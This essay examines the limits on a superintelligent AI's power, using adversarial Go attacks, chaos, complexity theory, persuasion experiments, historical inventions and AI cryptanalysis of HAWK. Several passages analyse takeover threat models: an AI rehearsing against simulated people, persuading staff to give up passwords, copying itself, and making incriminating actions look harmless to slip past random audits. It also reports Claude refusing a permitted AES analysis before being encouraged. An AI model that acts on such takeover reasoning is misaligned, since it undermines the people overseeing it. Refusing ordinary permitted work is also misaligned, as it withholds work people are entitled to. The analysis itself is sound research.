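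The first version of the attack got KataGo to pass too early, so the game ended while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and made a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group.

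The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs can beat the attacker, because it is good only at beating KataGo and not at Go in general. Ratings assume that a player who loses to amateurs will also lose to a champion, and these results contradict that assumption.

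People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The bot lost despite being better at ordinary Go and having a huge advantage in resources.

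This looks like good news for people who may one day have to overcome a more capable AI, especially since the weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. A retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, gives a figure of 27 percent when KataGo examined 65,536. After the developers added more examples, yet another attacker won 56 percent against the May 2024 version at the higher setting.
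- **Repeated attack and defense.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42 percent of its games at the higher setting.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a Go program with a transformer, the design behind most large language models. It lost 78 percent of its games at the higher setting.

They also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

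The defenses did help. Training against one fixed attack took little compute and worked well. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the defender examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might protect a Go program completely. But as of 2024, finding a new weakness often took much less compute than training the program that had it.

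KataGo came out in 2019 and many players had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these holes before their attack. They found the holes by using a large amount of computation and playing as many games as they liked against a copy that could not change. An AI company would have the same advantages in searching its own systems for holes. The search would be much harder for people facing an AI they had no copy of, or one that changed its behavior after each attempt.

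People also have weaknesses of this kind. Leela's training was a search for the mistakes people make, and it found enough of them to beat grandmasters from positions that would normally be lost. An AI could search for weaknesses in its human supervisors in much the same way. Whoever can study the other side more easily, and make more attempts without being harmed by the failures, will have an advantage that can't be seen by comparing intelligence or counting pieces.

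### Away from the board

Chess results can't be used to work out how large a disadvantage in resources intelligence can overcome in the world. titotal says that a side would need far more than 30 percent more people to have the equivalent of an extra queen, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. Leela's results show that even within chess, the disadvantage that skill can overcome depends on the opponent, the time limit and how the engine was trained.

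One difference between chess and a conflict with an AI is that both chess players can see every piece. An AI could hide what it was doing, as titotal's critics say, and people could hide how they were watching it. Secrecy helps whichever side is better at keeping its own secrets and guessing the other's, which may not be the side that is better at mathematics or programming.

Unlike chess players, the sides in a real conflict can also develop new technology. A rook's powers are fixed, but in a longer conflict, a side that was better at research might turn a small amount of equipment into a large advantage, if it could get its inventions built.

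Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides. Cortés got most of his army from other Mexican states. This could make persuasion far more valuable than it is in chess, because every person an AI won over would add to its resources and reduce its opponents'. People could also try to win over other AIs. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, allows something similar, since players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

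Finally, the world outside chess has no fixed board and no turns. A faster thinker cannot make two chess moves in a row, but an AI might act thousands of times before anyone responded, or people might shut down its computers first. A piece count can't be used to predict which would happen.

Leela also had the chance to practice. By December 2025, its handicap versions had played more than a million games online, and they could lose one and play another. An AI that tried to take control and failed might not get another try. But much of Leela's training was against programs that imitated people, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum discussion, describes Kaufman testing new versions against such programs too. An AI might similarly rehearse against simulated people. The chess programs imitate people well because they learned from records of human games. There are many records of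 people falling for scams and reusing passwords but none of people fighting a superintelligence, so an AI could rehearse some parts of a takeover much better than others.

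## Limits that bind any intelligence

No amount of thinking can overcome the limits that physics, mathematics and statistics set, just as no skill could let the chess engine Leela win with only a king. How much such a limit weakens the risk argument depends on how much headroom it leaves between human performance and the best performance possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most people can already play it perfectly. Chess turned out to have plenty. Planning ahead in pinball has very little, because even a far better mind could not predict where the ball will go after a few bounces.

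### Twelve bounces

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos makes such certainty impossible in our universe. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days a detailed simulation does worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. The paper assumes a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, so no real AI could predict anything that this one couldn't.

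Heninger (2023) works through a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls roll toward a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles this difference. By the time the balls have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

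2*L* × *d*/*R* = 5*d*.

Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because determining the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

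Better equipment helps little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimeter lets us predict about three bounces, and one a million times more accurate would let us predict only eight or nine more.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the chaotic part of the board. The limit on predicting the ball therefore does not limit the score. An AI trying to gain power could likewise prefer steps with predictable results, such as copying itself to a second computer.

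It could also correct its course. Heninger's calculation assumes nobody touches the ball after launch. If a player could nudge it after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimeter would grow to only about half a millimeter before the next nudge. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust what they do every day. This kind of control requires only short forecasts, but constant access to the system.

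Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous, but adds that few people's worries depend on it. Chaos has not prevented people from planning harvests and moon landings. A critic who claims it would stop an AI would have to show that people have already found almost everything that can be predicted.

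### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But they expect extra intelligence to help less and less as plans extend further into the future, because the results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. AI engineers would be very valuable, since a bridge design can be tested before the bridge is built. An AI chief executive would have much less of an advantage, since the only way to test a ten-year strategy is to follow it for ten years. They conclude that people with short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that had long-term goals of its own.

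Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Male doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much. Members of parliament scored 0.7 above the mean and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly.

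But in the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. AI Impacts adds that leaders may need other traits, such as charisma. Since few people are exceptional at both, companies may accept a little less intelligence to get more charisma, and an AI might not face that tradeoff. AI Impacts also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

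Research on forecasting partly supports both sides. Sotala's review *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes two projects by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In one, experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In the other, a forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days ahead. The tournament shows that there is room to improve on ordinary forecasters over months, but neither project gives evidence of such room over decades.

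Sotala also points out that an AI wouldn't need a complete plan at the start. Chess experts can't work out a winning strategy before the first move, but they respond to each new position better than novices. If a long conflict is mostly a series of short problems, it would suit the abilities that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have.

### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems are hard for any intelligence because the number of possible answers grows so fast. A driver who has to visit 60 places and return to the start has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Most computer scientists believe that no method can find the shortest trip quickly in every case. This would follow from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

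This limit is much weaker than it sounds because it applies only to methods that must work in every case. It would hold even if the only difficult cases were strange maps that no driver ever used. In 2006, researchers found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing. A driver can also settle for a good route, and a method from 1976 guarantees one at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

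In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of a related limit, known as VP ≠ VNP. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026) mentions the result. It concerns formulas such as the permanent, which can count the ways to give *n* workers one job each when not everyone can do every job. Any general method for computing the permanent using only addition, subtraction and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. But since 2001, computer scientists have had a much faster method, based on random sampling, that can estimate the count to within 1 percent.

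Hard cases are a bigger obstacle when somebody has chosen them deliberately, as in encryption. A random 256-bit key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and no AI could try them all. An AI would do better to look for a flaw in the cipher or trick somebody who has the key.

Matrix multiplication shows both room for improvement and a limit on it. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. For square matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the usual method takes about *n*³ arithmetic operations. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that the mathematician Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and that decades of further work lowered it to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial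 Packings*, then reached the same exponent by constructing the algorithm explicitly.

| Method | Exponent | Operations for *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | about 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

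On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can beat 9/4, which means nobody can reach the last row. If a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than a separate proof allows, so no faster method can exist. Aaronson had not expected any proof of a limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

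Human progress on the exponent had nearly stopped around 2.37, although further improvement was still possible, if less than many people working on it believed. We can't infer from one problem how much other tasks can be improved, but this one shows that a long period with little progress doesn't necessarily mean a limit is near. The result also gives an AI no power over anyone. Maier notes that it will not change practical computing, since it concerns how the work grows for extremely large matrices.

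### No free lunch

Kelly argued that nobody can optimize everything at once, and the "no free lunch" theorems seem to support this. David Wolpert and William Macready, who gave the theorems that name, proved in 1997 that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, opening the first box reveals nothing about the other two, so no way of choosing which box to open next is better than any other.

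Some critics of superintelligence argue that getting better at one kind of problem always means getting worse at another. They compare a superintelligence to an imaginary animal that hunts better than a pack of orcas, multiplies faster than bacteria and survives the heat of deep-sea vents. In their view, evolution could not produce such an animal.

But the theorem gives every possible arrangement equal weight, when in the real world some arrangements are more likely than others. Suppose a million boxes are in a row, with all the empty ones on the left and all the prizes on the right. Someone who opens the middle box, and then keeps halving the part of the row still in doubt, will find the boundary after 20 boxes. Someone who opens them in order from the left might have to open all million. The real world has many such regularities, and intelligence consists largely of finding and using them.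 People are better than lizards at solving real problems, which they would not be if those problems were an even mixture of all possible problems.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. Tradeoffs do exist, since computing power used to train an AI to play Go isn't available for training it to write code. But an AI in conflict with people would need to surpass them only in the abilities that decide the conflict, and the theorem gives no reason to think people are already as good at those as anything could be.

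### What thinking cannot find out

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 percent of the time, and someone wants to know which. It takes about 10,000 tosses for the one-point difference to be twice the typical sampling error. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test makes the best use of such data, so a superintelligence that saw the same tosses could do no better than any statistics student who ran that test.

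It might think of weighing the coin or measuring its edges, but that would mean collecting different data. Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" is sound if it means that when two theories both fit everything anyone has observed, only a new observation can show which one is right.

Sotala's review finds that human experts depend on data in much the same way. Practice improves people's judgment only if they get feedback. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are good at their job. Intelligence analysts face a different situation each time and may never find out whether they were right, so experience helps them much less. An AI would also learn little from guesses that nobody checked.

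Sotala nevertheless doubts that this would slow an AI down much, because existing records can provide feedback too. Chess students cover up a grandmaster's next move, guess it, and then look. An AI could do the same with the vast number of online conversations, predicting each reply before reading it. Mathematics and software security also require little contact with the outside world. Physics would probably require new experiments, but an AI could start with the subjects that don't. Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible.

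This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would have to learn everything slowly, from its own experience. It is less convincing about facts nobody has written down. An AI could not learn from millions of online arguments how the night staff at a particular data center respond to an alarm. It could find out by setting off the alarm, but then the staff would know that something was wrong.

### Persuasion as a test case

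Persuasion is a good test of these limits because it depends on predicting brains. According to AI Impacts, parts of the brain are sometimes chaotic, and uncertainty about them can grow in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain might therefore soon behave differently from the original. If so, an AI couldn't try a thousand sentences on a simulated person and be sure that the one that worked would also work on the real person. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on how well an AI could manipulate people is fairly low.

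*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more persuasive AI already is than people. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the human persuaders could win cash prizes. The table gives the change in agreement relative to a chat about something unrelated.

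| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems won mostly by writing more. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI had its advantage without simulating anyone's brain, so chaos was no obstacle to it.

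In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. But a difference of this size is far from control. Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, only 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

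Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people had not agreed to. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

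The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretive chatbot had seen it mention the policy. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but the share reached only 60 percent.

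The hidden persuasion had less effect than the open conversation partly because some people never saw it, but also because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full argument. If it affected only the 60 percent who saw it, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Both experiments tested current systems on political opinions and donations, so they can't show how persuasive a superintelligence could be. An AI trying to escape human control might also need to persuade only a few well-placed people instead of the public. If it approached 100 employees, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of giving it a password, it would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one. But on average 98 would refuse, and any of those could report it.

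### Feats and victories

The limits that mathematicians, physicists and statisticians can prove all leave an AI with something else to try.

| Limit | What no AI could do | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Predict a long chain of exact events | Choose predictable steps, or correct its course along the way |
| Complexity | Solve every case of a hard problem exactly | Solve easier cases, or accept good answers |
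| No free lunch | Beat other methods averaged over all possible problems | Beat people at the problems that occur on Earth |
| Need for data | Learn the result of an experiment by thinking | Use existing records, or do the experiment |

These limits block particular feats, but an AI doesn't need to be omnipotent to gain a decisive advantage. A limit would prevent that only if it also blocked the alternatives in the last column. The need for data comes closest to doing this, but it would be enough only if every route to control, including breaking into computers, required slow experiments in laboratories that people own.

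People can also make use of these limits. Suppose an AI's supervisors use a physical source of randomness to choose one in twenty of its actions for a careful check. No intelligence could predict which actions they would choose. If taking control required 50 incriminating actions, the AI would have about an 8 percent chance of completing them all unchecked. It could improve its chances by finding a plan with fewer such actions, or by making each one look harmless. Random checks would then help only if the supervisors could recognize a dangerous action, and they might fail to, just as the medieval builder could not tell what the sketch of an air conditioner was for.

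## What past technological surprises support

The medieval builder baffled by a sketch of an air conditioner is imaginary, but real experts have been just as wrong about what was possible. Defenders of the unknown-means argument often bring up the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stories like his could support four different claims:

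1. People sometimes achieve things by means that nobody had described beforehand.
2. Experts in the field fail to see this coming.
3. The surprise favors the more capable side.
4. It gives that side decisive power, and soon.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity by an unknown method needs all four, but most retellings of the Rutherford story include only the first two.

### Moonshine

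Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, and in 1932 two members of his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, were the first to split one with a machine. A newspaper quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* reported that this might multiply the world's electrical power by 160. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that such hopes were moonshine. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short wire report, reported the remark in New Zealand two days later.

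The arithmetic supported Rutherford. When Cockcroft and Walton fired protons at lithium, a proton carrying half a million electronvolts released about 17 million if it split a nucleus, or 34 times the energy it carried. But nearly all the protons missed. If one in a hundred million hits, the machine uses 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million it releases, or about three million times as much.

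Rutherford was right about every method he knew. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also understood better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and feared that someone might release it before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to the next day, September 12, as he crossed a street in London, though historians dispute the exact timing. He thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before and which nuclei do not repel because they have no electric charge. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would continue without a machine to drive it.

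Suppose each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. After *n* steps, one neutron has become

*k*ⁿ.

A physicist to whom Szilard explained the idea recalls on Web of Stories that if *k* is 2, there are about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. About eighty steps would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. If you start with a hundred neutrons, after fifty steps there is less than one left if *k* is 0.9, but nearly 12,000 if *k* is 1.1. So a chain reaction required a material with *k* above 1, which Szilard had not yet found.

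Szilard filed for a patent anyway, in 1934. It described a chain reaction in carbon and beryllium that relied on bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed. Another of its reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. One draft claim mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard removed it. A sensible physicist who read the patent in 1935 could have dismissed it as speculation. Szilard's experiments with beryllium failed.

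In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split. If the splitting also released spare neutrons, it could sustain the chain reaction Szilard had conceived in 1933. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote when people may die of it. The page merges this conversation with Szilard's 1933 idea, but the conversation took place in 1939, after the news from Berlin.

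The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells a shorter version, which the NZ Herald repeats, in which Rutherford dismissed atomic energy and Szilard worked out how to release it the next day. That version omits the five years in which Szilard did not know how to do it. The American Nuclear Society says his concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in Chicago on December 2, 1942, but this omits his earlier, unsuccessful work with beryllium.

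Even told in full, the history of nuclear energy is good evidence that a technology can work by means nobody described in advance. Nobody in 1933 had described splitting uranium with neutrons as a source of power. The result was less surprising than the means, since H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. The evidence that experts miss such things is more mixed. Rutherford missed this one, but an expert who gives something a 10 percent chance has not made much of a mistake if it happens.

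A defender of the risk argument can draw a better point from the history of fission. In 1934, Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of it without realizing. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few people took notice. A better reasoner could therefore have discovered fission from published results more than four years early. We would expect this if it is possible to reason much better than human scientists do. With Hitler already in power, those four years might have mattered enormously.

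### The astronomer and the flying machine

In October 1903, Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American scientists of his day, published an article explaining why the prospects for flying machines were poor, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

Newcomb's main argument was that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. A machine big enough to carry a person would therefore be much harder to keep up than a bird. He also asked how a pilot could ever stop, since only speed kept the machine up.

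The geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The doubled machine can carry its eightfold weight on four times the area if *v*² doubles, which means flying 41 percent faster. It then also needs about 41 percent more power for each pound of weight. Newcomb was right that size makes flight harder, but light gasoline engines could supply the extra power. Nor did anyone have to build a scaled-up bird, since two thin wings braced with wire weigh very little for their area. As for stopping, a pilot can tilt the nose up as the machine slows, which increases *C* and keeps it in the air until it is just above the ground.

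Other experts disagreed with Newcomb at the time. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was trying to launch a piloted machine that autumn, and it fell into the Potomac River twice. So the flight case supports only the weaker claim that an individual expert can be confidently wrong, not that experts as a group failed to see flight coming. Experts still made confident errors after airplanes had succeeded. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer as saying of an airliner that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built."

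In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb and Rutherford to illustrate two kinds of mistake. Newcomb's was a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. He thought human flight would require a new force, which the twentieth century might discover, but steel, cloth, wire and an engine were enough. Rutherford's was a failure of imagination, in which the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an essential fact that is still undiscovered.

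Clarke's two kinds of failure have different implications for the unknown-means argument. When experts fail from lack of nerve, a person or a machine without a laboratory could correct them by working through the known facts more carefully. When an essential fact is missing, thinking may suggest where to look, as it did for Szilard, but somebody still had to discover by experiment that uranium splits. This second kind of failure is also much harder to guard against, because a critic who says that no known process would let an AI do something can be right about the known processes, as Rutherford was, and still be wrong about what is possible.

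### Dismissals that turned out to be right

Clarke drew from such cases the law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The law fits the famous cases, but they became famous because the scientists were wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. It must have correctly turned away many inventors since, but hardly anyone can name one. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many physicists dismissed the claim, and nobody has built a power source based on it.

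Suppose experts dismiss a thousand ideas, and ten of them work. A writer looking for memorable examples will find the ten and conclude that experts are always wrong about what is impossible, although they were right 99 percent of the time. To find out how often experts are wrong, someone would have to record their dismissals before knowing which ideas work.

Hindsight also makes successful predictions look clearer than they were at the time. Szilard's patent looks prophetic to modern readers because they know which half-page to take seriously and can skip the material on paired neutrons. A reader in 1935 had to judge the whole patent, along with every other hopeful patent on the transmutation of elements.

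People forget confident predictions of success in the same way. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying a power grid. Between 1946 and 1961, the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered airplane, then gave up, largely because the shielding needed to protect the crew was so heavy. The engineers who worked on it had just seen nuclear physics produce one extraordinary success, and they had money and government support.

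AI also arrived later than predicted. Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would fool the judges in a short conversation 30 percent of the time, and the founders of the field proposed in 1955 to make a significant advance on machine intelligence in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues note that this proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its time because it came from the leading researchers, yet it was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field, did much better. Armstrong and colleagues also found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with no apparent difference between experts and everyone else. In the last few years, however, forecasts have more often underestimated the speed of progress.

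A defender can accept all this and reply that if 1 percent of dismissed ideas work, ten in every thousand are still surprises, and an AI needs only one. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats expert dismissal as proof that an idea won't work. But most surprises, such as photography and penicillin, are no use for taking over anything. The defender would also need historical evidence that surprises often give one side control over another, which is the subject of the third and fourth claims.

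### Who gained, and when

Flight is an awkward case for the third claim. Langley had $50,000 from the War Department and the resources of a national institution, while the Wrights owned a bicycle shop and spent about a thousand dollars. The Wrights were arguably more capable in what mattered, because they tested wings in a homemade wind tunnel and understood that a pilot must be able to balance the machine. But if "more capable" just means "better at whatever turned out to work", the claim is true by definition.

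Inventing the airplane did not give the United States a lasting lead either. Italy was the first country to use airplanes in war, when its pilots dropped small bombs in Libya in 1911, eight years after the Wrights' first flight. By the First World War every major power had airplanes, and American pilots fought mostly in French and British ones.

The atomic bomb fits the third claim better, though in a way that favors the critics. Although Germans discovered fission, Germany never built a bomb. The United States built one with the help of refugees like Szilard, at a cost of about two billion dollars. More than four-fifths of the money went into the factories that separated uranium and made plutonium. The United States was more capable in science, but it was also vastly richer, safe from bombing, and able to build and staff whole new towns in Tennessee and Washington State. An AI would need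 some equivalent of that workforce and those factories for any plan that required making something on that scale.

Hiroshima came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea and about six years and eight months after the discovery of fission, a period that fell mostly during a world war. A faster thinker might have saved most of the five years before fission was discovered, but would have saved much less of the time spent on construction. The bomb was certainly powerful, and Japan surrendered within days of the second one, but Japan was already losing the war badly. The United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the world, and the monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

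Cortés's conquest of Mexico looks more like a sudden takeover, and horses and steel were new there, but he also depended on local allies. The first claim therefore has plenty of support, and the second has a fair amount once correct dismissals are counted. The third is true in some cases, usually where the more inventive side also had the means to exploit its discoveries. A sudden AI takeover requires the fourth to hold with days of warning instead of years, and neither the bomb nor the airplane supports that.

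A defender of the risk arguments might object that all these inventors were human. If an AI made a hundred such discoveries in a year, the slow progress of past discoveries would be a poor guide to what came next. That is possible, but evidence for it would have to come from AI systems, not from the history of human inventors.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

AI began to provide some evidence in 2026. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today if anyone built a large enough one. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack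 on HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would provide a way to attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

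The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One of the Claude agents rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second agent worked out how to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended tools every specialist knew about and applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. In Clarke's terms, the reviewers' failure was closer to a failure of nerve than of imagination, since the facts were already available. In Yudkowsky's terms, it was the weak form of surprise, since specialists could follow the attack afterward. Anyone who doubted the attack could run the code and see it recover a key.

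Anthropic's attack on HAWK was not the first surprise of this kind. In 2022, two human mathematicians showed how to completely break SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competitions, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic calls its own attack an expected result, because the competition exists to expose weak schemes before anyone relies on them. The cryptographers had planned for unknown flaws, though they could not have identified the one in HAWK in advance.

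A second result from the same project shows that a surprising discovery may be worth little to an attacker. The cipher AES protects a large share of the world's data by scrambling it in ten or more rounds. Researchers often study weakened versions, and Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a version with seven rounds. Claude at first refused to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher encouraged it, Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best.

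This attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years, and the attack would not break the full cipher. Claude took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was right. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look correct. An AI working alone would have the same problem with any discovery it could not test by running it.

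### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

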